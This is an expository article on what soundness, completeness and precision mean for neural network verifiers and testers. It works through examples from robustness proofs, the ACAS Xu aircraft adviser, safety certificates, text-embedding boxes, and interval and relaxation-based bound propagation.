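# Soundness and completeness in verifying and testing neural networks

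## What soundness, completeness and precision mean

A neural network is a mathematical function whose constants, called weights, are set by training on data. Engineers use neural networks to recognise images, steer vehicles and advise pilots. For some of these uses, a good average score on test data is not enough, and people want to know that the network never produces a certain bad output for any input in some range. A verifier tries to prove this property, while a tester runs the network on chosen inputs to look for a violation. A tool of either kind is sound if it never passes a network that violates the property, and complete if it always passes one that satisfies it. Precision is the share of a tool's alarms that point to real violations.

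Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, trace "soundness" to mathematical logic, where a deductive system is sound if it proves only valid arguments. Compiler writers and people who build bug-finding tools adopted the word, but its meaning shifted. Today two competent authors can define a sound tool in ways that look like opposites.

### The question about a network

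Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b, which gives Wx + b. Between layers, the network applies a simple nonlinear function to every number. The most common choice in verification research is the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single formula of the form Wx + b.

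*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −2 and 2. Two hidden units compute a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0), and the output is y = −a − b. The property to prove is that y is always greater than −5. At least one of a and b is always zero, and the other equals |x₁ + x₂|, so y = −|x₁ + x₂|. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, y is never below −4, and the property holds.

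Larger problems have the same form. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write it as

h(x) > 0 for every x in C.

Here C is a region of inputs, and h is the network followed by a scoring function that is positive exactly when the output is acceptable. In the small example, C is the square of allowed inputs and h(x) = y + 5. For an image classifier, C might be a small box around one photograph, and h the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. An input in C with h(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample, and a single counterexample refutes the property. Because C contains infinitely many real-valued inputs, the property can't be proved by testing inputs one at a time, however many pass. Bunel and colleagues stress the difference between proving that no counterexample exists and failing to find one.

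### Two errors and three verdicts

Suppose first that a tool either passes a property or raises an alarm. Four outcomes are possible.

| | Tool passes the property | Tool raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Property holds** | correct pass | false alarm |
| **Property is violated** | missed violation | caught violation |

A verifier is sound if every property it declares to hold does hold, which leaves the lower left cell empty. It is complete if it confirms every property that holds, at least given enough time, which leaves the upper right cell empty. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses these definitions for network verifiers, and they match the usage of most of that field.

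Both errors occur easily on the two-unit network. A fast method that bounds a and b separately finds that each lies between 0 and 4, and can conclude only that y is at least −8. This bound is correct but too weak to prove y > −5, so the method fails to verify a property that holds. The property y > −3.9 is false, but it fails only where |x₁ + x₂| is 3.9 or more, in two small corners that make up 1/1,600 of the square. A tester that draws 1,000 inputs at random will miss both corners slightly more than half the time. If it then reports that the property holds, it has missed a violation.

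The low-compute method in this example would normally report "unknown" rather than "violated", which would be false. Szász and colleagues accordingly allow a verifier three outputs: true, false and unknown. An "unknown" is never a false statement, but it has the same effect as an alarm for an engineer who needs a pass before installing the network, so it is natural to count it as one. A false alarm then occurs whenever a property holds but the verifier does not return "holds".

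The third verdict also exposes an ambiguity in "complete". Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, define a sound verifier as one whose proofs are all valid and whose counterexamples are all genuine, so soundness covers both definite verdicts. They call a verifier complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. A verifier that is sound and complete in their sense is also complete in the narrower sense of passing every property that holds, since such a property has no genuine counterexample and "holds" is the only verdict left. The converse fails because a sound verifier could eventually pass every property that holds and still run forever on some that are violated. A user watching it run could not tell whether the property was violated or would eventually be proved.

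A complete method answers in finite time, but that can still be longer than anyone will wait. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports experiments with α,β-CROWN, a leading network verifier, under a limit of 45 seconds of search per query. The underlying method is sound and complete, but 1% of the queries on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 5% of those on TaxiNet, a network for taxiing aircraft, ran out of time and ended as "unknown". Because completeness describes what a method would deliver with unlimited time, an incomplete method may well settle more properties within a practical time limit.

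### Why authors seem to contradict each other

Definitions of "sound" conflict most clearly in research on data races. A data race is a programming error in which two threads access the same memory at the same time, at least one of them writing, and nothing enforces their order. *Beyond Locks and Thread IDs* (Bund, Erhard and colleagues, 2026) describes sound analyses as those guaranteed to flag every potential race, and adds that they typically produce false alarms. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms to Predict Short Races* (Zhang, 2026) instead uses "sound" for detection in which a reported race is evidence that a real one exists.

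*From Soundiness to Soundness*, by Smaragdakis, reconciles the two senses with a rule taken from logic. An analysis is sound if its claim implies the truth, and complete if the truth implies its claim. Applying the rule requires settling which claim the output stands for, and that claim often exists only in the user's mind. Bund and colleagues analyse source code without running it, and the valuable claim is that if no race is reported, there is none. Zhang's algorithms examine the recording of a single run. Another run might behave differently, so the absence of a reported race means little, and the valuable result is a reported race. A type checker, which looks for operations on the wrong kind of data, is like Bund and colleagues' analysis. Its claim is that a well-typed program will have no type errors when it runs, so a sound type checker misses no type errors. The abstract of Smaragdakis's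 2016 talk at SPLASH, a programming conference, accordingly describes the typical static and dynamic senses as complements.

The rule works only for an exactly stated claim. Zhang points out that if a recording contains a happens-before race, then some valid reordering of the recorded events brings two conflicting accesses together. But the method can also flag pairs that no valid reordering brings together. It is therefore sound for the claim "this recording shows a race" but unsound for the claim "these two accesses race". A programmer would probably take the report to mean the second.

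In *Soundness and completeness*, Bertrand Meyer, a software engineer at ETH Zurich, considers an analysis that looks for dead code, meaning code that can never run, and wrongly labels some reachable code as dead. If a style checker uses the analysis to warn programmers about dead code, the mistake is a false alarm and the analysis is incomplete. If a compiler uses it to delete dead code and make the program smaller, the compiler will delete something the program needs, and the analysis is unsound. The output and the mistake are the same in both cases, but dead code counts as a violation for the style checker and as the desirable case for the compiler. Reversing what counts as desirable swaps soundness and completeness, which Meyer calls duality.

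A verifier is sound if every property it passes holds. A sound verifier therefore never passes a violated property, so if every property it does not pass counts as a reported bug, it reports every bug. That is completeness for a bug finder, and Smaragdakis sums it up as "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". When a verifier can also return "unknown", this duality depends on the convention that "unknown" counts as a bug report. A verifier that returns "unknown" for a violated property can still be sound, but few people would say it found the bug. Boetius and colleagues avoid the problem by separately requiring "holds" and "violated" to be correct.

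A reader of Meyer's blog objected that his definitions were backwards and that a sound tool should be one that reports only real errors. Meyer replied that if passing implies the absence of errors, then errors imply rejection. He is right for a tool meant to pass correct programs. The reader's definition suits a tool meant to find failures, which is the purpose of much neural network testing. For example, an attack that returns an input on which the network demonstrably fails is sound for reported failures, even if it misses others.

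Labels borrowed from statistics add to the confusion. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Static & dynamic analysis* equate soundness with having no false negatives, whereas *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of networks, equates it with having no false positives. Both describe the same guarantee, because a "positive" is an alarm in the slides and a property that the verifier has certified in *FAME*. Meyer rightly advises against using these labels at all in program analysis. They are easy to confuse, and he swaps two of them in one sentence of the article.

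Even within network verification, an influential paper by Bunel and colleagues departs from common usage. It sorts algorithms into three groups: "unsound" ones can prove only that some false properties are false, "incomplete" ones can prove only that some true properties are true, and "complete" ones can report all correct properties. An attack that never reports a bogus counterexample is therefore "unsound" here, and a "complete" algorithm gives correct answers for both true and false properties. Readers should usually take "complete verifier" in the literature to mean sound as well as complete, even where the author mentions only completeness.

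"Precision" also has several meanings. In statistics, it is the share of alarms that are real. The Washington slides use it in that sense and also for how small an estimated range is, so that "x lies between 0 and 4" is more precise than "x lies between 0 and 100"; "tightness" is the safer word for this. Engineers also use "single precision" and "double precision" for the number of bits a computer uses for each number. "Completeness" and "soundness" have other technical senses too. In the theory of abstraction, an abstraction is complete when it loses nothing relevant to the property. In cryptography, the soundness error is the chance that a false statement gets past a checker.

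### A thousand properties

Suppose a verifier and a tester each check the same 1,000 properties, of which 900 hold and 100 are violated. The verifier proves 720 of them and raises an alarm on the other 280, by either producing a counterexample or returning "unknown". Because the verifier is sound, its alarms include all 100 violated properties, along with 180 that hold. The tester searches for counterexamples, finds them for 60 properties, and passes the other 940.

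| | Verifier | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passes | 720 | 900 |
| False alarms | 180 | 0 |
| Caught violations | 100 | 60 |
| Missed violations | 0 | 40 |
| Precision (alarms that are real) | 100/280 = 35.7% | 60/60 = 100% |
| Recall (violations caught) | 100/100 = 100% | 60/100 = 60% |
| Passes that are correct | 720/720 = 100% | 900/940 = 95.7% |

The verifier is sound and incomplete. The tester is unsound but complete, because it passes every property that holds. Szász and colleagues observe that this applies to any heuristic search that returns "true" when it finds no failing input, since it cannot find one where none exists. A more cautious tester would report "unknown" for the 940 properties. That would make it sound without improving its search, but it would never pass any property.

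*RacerF* (2025), a paper on race detection in C code, gives a similar example with real counts from 116 student programs, 29 of which had an identified race. The analyser Goblint reported races in 27 of the 29 and in 40 of the other 87, for a precision of 40% and a recall of 93%. The RacerF tool reported races in 16 of the 29 and in none of the others, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 55%. These figures are somewhat uncertain because nobody had proved the 87 programs free of races. Other tools had found none in them, but a few of Goblint's 40 apparent false alarms may be real.

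Because perfect soundness is rare, Meyer's article also considers degrees of soundness, but it measures them in two different ways. It first links quantitative soundness to recall, the share of violations that the tool catches. Later it defines quantitative soundness as a/(a + m), where a is the number of correct passes and m the number of missed violations. This is the share of passes that are correct. For the tester above, the first measure gives 60% and the second 95.7%. Both reach 100% when the tool misses no violations, but otherwise they measure different things. A developer can use recall to judge how likely the tool is to catch a violation that is there. A buyer deciding how far to trust a pass needs the share of correct passes, which depends heavily on how common violations were before testing. For example, a tester that finds nothing and passes all 1,000 properties has a recall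 of zero, but 90% of its passes are still correct.

### Extremes, limits and "soundiness"

A tool can trivially satisfy either definition alone. A tool that passes everything, like that feeble tester, is complete, because it passes every property that holds. Raising an alarm on everything makes a tool sound, because it never passes a property that is false; in the example it would produce 1,000 alarms at a precision of 10%. Meyer mentions a bank that prevents all fraud by blocking every card transaction. Soundness or completeness alone is therefore a poor guide to a tool's usefulness, and a report that gives one should give some measure of the other.

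Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, prevents a verifier for ordinary programs from being both sound and complete. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The proof is by reduction from the halting problem, which is known to be unsolvable. For example, suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given program computes squares. To find out whether a program P halts on an input i, one would write a new program that first runs P on i and then returns the square of its own input. The new program computes squares exactly if P halts on i, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem.

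The theorem rules out only a procedure that always decides and is always right, across all programs in a general-purpose language. Sound tools that sometimes answer "unknown" remain possible, as do tools that answer correctly for a large class of programs, and Meyer notes that termination checkers of this sort work well in practice. The theorem also depends on the difference between completeness and always deciding. Given unlimited time, running a program and waiting is sound and complete for the claim "this program halts", because every program that halts will eventually be seen to halt, but it never gives an answer for programs that run forever. The theorem does not apply to a trained ReLU network, which performs a fixed number of operations with no loops. An exact answer is possible for such a network, and the obstacle is the amount of computation it takes. Meyer's remark that soundness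 and completeness exclude each other for all sufficiently interesting problems is therefore too strong for these networks.

There is also a practical limit, because languages such as Java let a program load new code while it runs, or choose which function to call by assembling its name from text. An analysis that allowed for every possibility in these cases would produce almost no useful results. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto in a computer science magazine, says the usual response is to treat soundness as an engineering choice, and criticises most researchers for being unaware of how much unsoundness this leaves. Smaragdakis defines a "soundy" analysis as one that handles most of the language soundly but deliberately mishandles a subset of features that experts recognise. He says that no practical whole-program static analysis meant to capture every possible behaviour is truly sound,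 and that the published proofs of soundness concern a restricted language.

A small example of the same problem appears in the *RacerF* counts, where RacerF and Goblint missed the same two races because neither tool supports a particular way of initialising locks. Smaragdakis has also tried the opposite policy, an analysis that draws a conclusion only where it can guarantee it. On realistic programs it gives an answer for about 40% of the variables, a fair indication of how much coverage is lost by requiring full soundness. Network verifiers face few language features of this sort, but their proofs have a similar limit. Szász and colleagues argue that these proofs apply to an ideal function on real numbers, while the deployed program computes something slightly different.

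### Is soundness worth its cost?

Meyer would give up completeness before soundness, because a false alarm wastes somebody's time, whereas a missed error can do real damage. He concludes that "soundness, in other words, is essential". Xie and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether soundness is good or bad without estimating three things for a particular application: the errors a tool misses, the computation it needs, and the time it takes from its users, much of which they spend sifting spurious warnings.

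Xie and colleagues support this with examples from history. The most widely used languages of the 1980s, C and C++, deliberately had unsound type systems because designers expected sound ones to be slow and awkward. Java, a widely used language with a type system intended to be sound, appeared only in the mid-1990s. The first successful checkers for concurrency errors observed programs as they ran, so they could miss anything the test runs did not exercise. Xie and colleagues predicted that unsound tools would come first in almost every field. They expected sound tools to follow where soundness adds little burden or where a single missed bug could be catastrophic, and expected most of these sound tools to need some extra information from the programmer.

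Meyer partly agrees with Xie and colleagues. He writes that "false alarms kill an analyzer", because people stop reading the output, and that a tool must come very close to completeness if anyone is to adopt it. This is the same usability cost that Xie and colleagues describe. But Meyer would have a builder justify each departure from soundness, while Xie and colleagues would have the builder justify soundness too.

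In the example above, the verifier raises 180 false alarms and the tester misses 40 violations. If we ignore computation, the verifier is the better choice when a missed violation is more than 180/40 = 4.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. A missed violation may well be less harmful than that in a photo-sorting application, but it is surely far more harmful in a network that helps keep aircraft apart, which is the sort of use verification researchers usually have in mind.

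*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the scoring rules of the field's annual contest: 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and a deduction of 150 for a wrong result. A tool that is unsure gains on average from guessing only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. A false alarm returned as "unknown" forfeits the 10 points for a correct answer. A missed violation forfeits those 10 and loses another 150, so the contest in effect treats it as 16 times as bad. Before the contest rescales its scores, the tester in the example would earn 3,600 points and the verifier 7,200, even if the verifier returned "unknown" for all 280 of its alarms. The organisers generally do not know the true answer in advance, and when tools disagree they accept "violated" only from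 a tool that supplies a valid counterexample, so a wrong "holds" goes unpenalised if nobody finds one.

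## Stating the property a network must satisfy

A sound verifier gives no false results about the property it is given, but a person has to write that property first. If the property has the form "h(x) > 0 for every x in C", that person chooses both the region C and the scoring function h, and no verifier checks whether those choices match what people wanted. The property is easy to write for a program that sorts a list, because the output must contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. For a program that recognises cats, a full specification would have to pick out every array of pixel values that shows a cat. Nobody knows how to write that down, which is why people train a network for the task. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that machine learning is traditionally used where people have example inputs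 and outputs but no general algorithm for getting from one to the other.

It is also hard to say which inputs matter. Most arrays of pixel values look like static, and a cat detector's output on them is unimportant. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "data manifold" for the inputs a network will meet in operation, and argue that specifications should cover only those. The data manifold usually has no precise mathematical definition either, so people usually substitute small regions around the training examples.

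### A small box around one image

Researchers therefore verify narrower properties, and robustness is the most common. For an image x̂ that people have labelled as class c, robustness means that the network gives c the highest score for every image x in which no pixel differs from its value in x̂ by more than ε. These images form a box around x̂. The property extends the label of x̂ to the whole box, so nobody has to define what makes an image belong to class c.

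Cordeiro and colleagues give a slightly different definition:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

Here f is the network, and ε and δ are small constants. This property limits how far the scores move, but it doesn't guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. A tiny change in the scores can swap two classes that are almost tied, while a large one may leave the prediction unchanged if the top class is well ahead.

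The usual summary figure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a given ε. Ladner and colleagues report it for several networks trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One classifies 83.54% of the test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at ε = 2/255, or two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.58%, so the true share could be as high as 72.6%. A network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255 has 57.19% accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy.

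These percentages describe labelled test images. A user can also run the verifier on a new photograph, but without a label it can prove only that the network gives the same answer for all images near the photograph, and that answer may be wrong.

### When the right answer changes inside the box

The robustness property assumes that the correct label is the same everywhere in the box. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) showed that this assumption can be false. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues took a published classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4, for pixel values from 0 to 1, and looked for images inside boxes of that size that people would read as a different digit. They call these invariance-based adversarial examples, because the network's answer stays the same when it should change.

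Their automated method took images of other digits, shifted and rotated them slightly, chose the one closest to the original, and made the original as similar to it as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. At least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the 100 automated images and 88% of the hand-edited ones. The classifier kept the original label on 96% of the automated images. It agreed with the human labels on only 63% of the automated images and 12% of the hand-edited ones.

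Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that the proof of robustness was correct. But a network proved robust around an image of a 3 must classify every image in the box as a 3, so the proof guarantees a mistake on any image in the box that now shows a 5.

A smaller box reduces this problem. An ε of 0.4 is more than 12 times the larger CIFAR-10 value above. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, so label changes are probably much rarer at 2/255 or 8/255. But a small box leaves out many harmless changes. Moving a digit one pixel to the left can turn some pixels from black to white, and a box large enough to include that change would include nearly every possible image.

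An ideal measure of distance would always place images with the same label closer to each other than to images with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it and one labelled example of each class could classify a new image correctly by finding the nearest example. Specifying the ideal region is therefore as hard as defining the classes themselves.

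### Rules for an aircraft adviser

Some tasks come with rules that experts can state directly. ACAS Xu advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, and its neural networks are the oldest benchmark in the field. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to an intruding aircraft and the angles and speeds involved. It returns a score for each of five options: strong left turn, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong right turn, and "clear of conflict". The system advises the option with the lowest score.

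The engineers who designed the software also formulated the properties. Property 3, for example, is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Formally, the region C is a box given by five intervals, one for each measurement. If y₀ is the score for "clear of conflict" and y₁ to y₄ are the others, the condition is

y₀ > min(y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄) for every x in C.

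Ladner and colleagues list ten properties, though Cordeiro and colleagues count nine. The competition checks the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances. Each network has only 300 neurons, but the original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

These properties need no labelled examples, and their regions correspond clearly to real situations. But they only partly describe good advice. A network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy Property 3, even when the safe turn was to the right.

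### A certificate for every state

For a controller that acts repeatedly, a guarantee about one decision isn't enough. A robot can be a safe distance from a wall and still be moving too fast to stop. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, address this by training a second network V, called a safety certificate, to mark the states from which the system stays safe indefinitely. A state x is a list of numbers such as position and speed. Let c(x) ≤ 0 mean that the state is safe at that moment, and let g(x) be the state one step later. V marks a state when V(x) ≤ 0, and the certificate is valid if two conditions hold for every x:

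1. V(x) ≤ 0 implies c(x) ≤ 0.
2. V(x) ≤ 0 implies V(g(x)) ≤ 0.

The first condition means that every marked state is safe, and the second that every marked state leads to another marked state. By induction, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe forever. A single exception could break the induction, so the proof has to cover the entire state space instead of small boxes around samples. Yang and colleagues report that verifying even a fairly small network with a four-number state can take more than two hours. Their cersyve benchmark contains nine control tasks, with states of two to six numbers.

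A valid certificate can also be useless. If V is positive everywhere, it marks no states and satisfies both conditions trivially. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, training on counterexamples sometimes shrank the marked region until it disappeared. A proof of the two conditions should therefore come with the size of the marked region.

The function g raises another difficulty because it is a model of the physical system. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, verify their certificates against a ReLU network that approximates the system's behaviour. Their safety theorem assumes that this approximation equals the true behaviour at every marked state, which is unlikely to hold exactly for a network fitted to sampled data. They also used a certificate to override unsafe commands on a small physical race car,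 and recorded no violations on a real circuit. This test is good evidence that the approximation was adequate there, but it is not part of the proof.

### Sentences turned into vectors

Text is harder to handle because a sentence can't be changed by plus or minus ε. The safeNLP benchmark has two classifiers that could screen messages to a chatbot, one trained on questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and the other on medical queries. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, its embedding. A small network with 128 hidden units then classifies the vector.

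To build a region, they take a sentence from the positive class and generate variants that should mean the same thing, by changing characters or words or by having another language model reword it. They then draw the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants. If the i-th number ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ across the variants, the region is

lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for i = 1, …, 30.

The network must assign the positive class to every point in the box. The competition uses 1,080 such boxes. The proof covers only the small network, not Sentence-BERT.

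A box can be too small because it depends on the variants somebody thought to generate. A user may phrase the same question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof does not rule out failure. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, found that verified boxes contained at most 47.67% of newly generated sentences, so more than half had no guarantee. They call this coverage encouraging because the boxes fill only a tiny fraction of the embedding space, and randomly placed boxes would be expected to contain far fewer sentences.

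The same box can also be too large. In two dimensions, variants at (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce a box that contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), although neither variant is near those corners. A 30-dimensional box has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion. Almost none of its points can be the embedding of a sentence, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many points in the box. A verifier may therefore return a genuine counterexample that no message could produce. The box may also contain the embedding of a sentence with a different meaning, in which case the property requires the wrong answer, as it did for the altered digits.

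Cordeiro and colleagues call the mismatch between meaningful objects and the vectors that represent them the embedding gap. They divide a guarantee about a complete program into three proofs:

1. The network satisfies a property stated in terms of vectors.
2. Any network that satisfies this property behaves as intended on the real objects, once the conversions into and out of vectors are included.
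3. A program that uses such a network satisfies its own specification.

A network verifier supplies only the first proof. For safeNLP, the second proof would have to show that every rewording of a sentence falls inside that sentence's box, and nobody has defined "every rewording" mathematically.

The gap is sometimes less serious. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that can be only "yes" or "no", encoded as 0 and 1. Verifiers commonly allow every number in between, because listing the permitted values makes the search take much more computation. Twenty such inputs have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. A proof over the whole interval still covers both real answers, but the verifier may also report a counterexample at a value such as 0.97, which no real input can take. The engineer then gets what is in effect a false alarm.

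### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

A property must be written in a format the verifier can parse. Most network verifiers read VNN-LIB, a text format for properties; the network is stored in a separate file. Version 1.0 could describe only one network with one input array and one output array. It also had no formal syntax or semantics, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a one-line robustness formula could take a couple of thousand lines in this version. Users also had to write the negation of the intended property, because a VNN-LIB file describes the conditions a counterexample would satisfy.

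These limits affected what people verified. Ladner and colleagues describe a power-grid benchmark whose creators wanted to check physical constraints involving sines and cosines. VNN-LIB had no such functions, so the creators built the constraints into the network as extra layers. As a result, the network being tested differed slightly from the one that makes the predictions.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version of VNN-LIB with a formal grammar and an exact mathematical meaning for each query. A property can now involve several networks, several copies of one network, multiple inputs and outputs, and values from hidden layers. Anyone writing a query must also declare the number format. They can choose real numbers, but the verdict may then not hold for the running program.

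Allowing two copies of a network makes it much easier to state properties that compare two inputs. Monotonicity, for example, requires f(x′) to be at least f(x) whenever x and x′ are identical except that one chosen measurement is larger in x′. A specification can also require a network to give nearly the same outputs after retraining or conversion to a smaller number format, and neither this property nor monotonicity needs labelled examples.

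Global robustness applies the robustness requirement to every pair of nearby inputs. Any classifier with continuous scores that uses at least two classes has a boundary between them, and two inputs on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close together, so no useful classifier satisfies the simplest version of this property. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker version that permits changes of class only near the boundary, where the network is unsure.

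In the 2026 competition, 200 of the 3,618 instances, from four benchmarks, were available only in the new format. The new version's arithmetic is still limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it lacks sines and cosines. More fundamentally, a better language helps only people who can already define their property mathematically, and it doesn't supply a definition of a cat or of a paraphrase.

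### What a partial property still excludes

A property can be worth proving even if it doesn't capture everything people want. A proof of Property 3 doesn't show that ACAS Xu gives good advice, but it rules out one specific, dangerous failure across infinitely many situations. Property 3 is worth proving because any acceptable adviser would have to satisfy it, so a violation is certainly a fault.

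It is therefore useful to check whether a perfect system would satisfy a proposed property. Robustness at ε = 0.4 on handwritten digits fails this check, because a perturbation that large can change the digit itself, and a perfect classifier would then change its answer. Robustness at 2/255 on photographs very likely passes for most images, and a proof of it excludes every attack within the box. The conditions on a safety certificate pass if the marked region isn't empty and the model of the system is accurate. It is unclear whether the safeNLP property passes, because a perfect classifier has to be right only about points that come from sentences, so it could violate the property without misjudging any message.

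## Proving a property with bounds that cover every output

A verifier can calculate a set that is certain to contain every output the network produces from a region of inputs, instead of running the network on those inputs one at a time. If every point in the set satisfies the property, the property holds throughout the region. The set is an over-approximation, so it usually includes some outputs the network can't produce from that region. Most research on this approach is about keeping that excess small with a reasonable amount of computation.

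### From the input region to a covering set

A network applies a sequence of layers g₁, g₂, …, gₙ. For each layer g, the verifier needs a version g# that takes a set of values and returns another set. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, call g# sound if

g(S) ⊆ g#(S) for every set S that the method can represent,

where g(S) is the set of values the layer really produces from S. The proof then takes three steps:

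1. Choose a set S₀ that contains the input region C.
2. Compute S₁ = g₁#(S₀), then S₂ = g₂#(S₁), and so on up to Sₙ.
3. Return "holds" if every point in Sₙ is acceptable.

Soundness follows by induction over the layers. Any input in C lies in S₀. If the network's values after i layers lie in Sᵢ, then its values after the next layer lie in gᵢ₊₁(Sᵢ), and therefore in Sᵢ₊₁. So the final output lies in Sₙ. This argument holds even if the sets are much larger than they need to be, so a crude method is as sound as a refined one.

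If Sₙ contains an unacceptable point, either some input in C produces that point or one of the steps added it although no input produces it. The verifier can't distinguish these cases using Sₙ alone, so it has to return "unknown" unless every point in Sₙ is unacceptable. In that case, every input in C is a counterexample, and "violated" is correct. This can't happen when the property fails for only some inputs in C, because Sₙ then also contains acceptable outputs.

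The simplest covering sets are boxes, which give each number its own lower and upper bound. Computing with them is called interval analysis. The lower bound of a sum is the sum of the lower bounds, and the upper bound is the sum of the upper bounds. Multiplying by a constant multiplies both bounds, and swaps them if the constant is negative. A ReLU applies to each bound separately. For a whole layer Wx + b, with x between l and u, the new box has centre W(l + u)/2 + b and half-width |W|(u − l)/2, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. Computing this box takes two matrix multiplications, about twice the work of running the layer once. These rules assume exact arithmetic, which a real computer doesn't provide.

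### A network to bound by hand

Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(2x), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = c + h₁ − h₂,

where c is a constant. The property is that y is positive. Since h₁ is always exactly twice h₂, y equals c + ReLU(x), and its smallest value is c. The property therefore holds whenever c is positive.

Interval analysis bounds h₁ between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1. The lowest value these ranges allow for y is c + 0 − 1 = c − 1. Reaching this value would require h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 together, which is impossible.

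The triangle relaxation keeps some of the connection between each unit and its input. If the input z of a ReLU can be anything from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU is "unstable", meaning that it can be either on or off. The relaxation then allows any output r with

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of r against z, these three lines enclose a triangle. It is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Convexity matters because linear programming can efficiently minimise a linear formula over a convex set with straight sides. For an input between −1 and 1, the upper line gives the bound r ≤ (z + 1)/2, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*.

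In the example, h₂ is at most (x + 1)/2, and h₁ is at least 0 and at least 2x. This gives

y ≥ c + max(0, 2x) − (x + 1)/2.

The right-hand side decreases from x = −1 to x = 0 and increases after that, so its minimum is c − 0.5, at x = 0. At this input, the relaxation allows h₂ = 0.5, although the real h₂ is 0.

| c | True minimum | Intervals | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6, unknown | −0.1, unknown |
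| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3, unknown | 0.2, holds |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2, holds | 0.7, holds |

The property is true in all three rows. If c were −0.2, it would be false, and the triangle relaxation would place y between −0.7 and 0.8 and return "unknown", as it does for the true property at c = 0.4. Splitting the input range at x = 0 would remove the relaxation's error, because each unit is linear on either side.

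### Keeping track of how neurons depend on one another

Interval analysis gives loose bounds because it treats every number as if it could vary independently. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The result is always 0, but interval analysis subtracts one range from the other and returns the range from −1 to 1.

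Zonotopes avoid this mistake. A zonotope method writes each number as a constant plus multiples of shared symbols e₁, e₂, …, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. If x = 0.5 + 0.5e₁, then x − x is exactly 0, and repeated symbols in any other linear combination also combine exactly. At an unstable ReLU, the method bounds the output between two parallel lines and adds a new symbol for the position between them. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) identifies these parallel lines as the main restriction. The method also has to store a list of coefficients for each neuron, which gets longer with every unstable ReLU in the earlier layers.

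The zonotope does no better than intervals at proving the example. Its upper line for h₁ is x + 1, so the parallel lower line is x. At x = −1, the lower line allows h₁ = −1, although a ReLU's output is never negative. The lower bound on y is c − 1, but the upper bound improves from c + 2 with intervals to c + 1.5.

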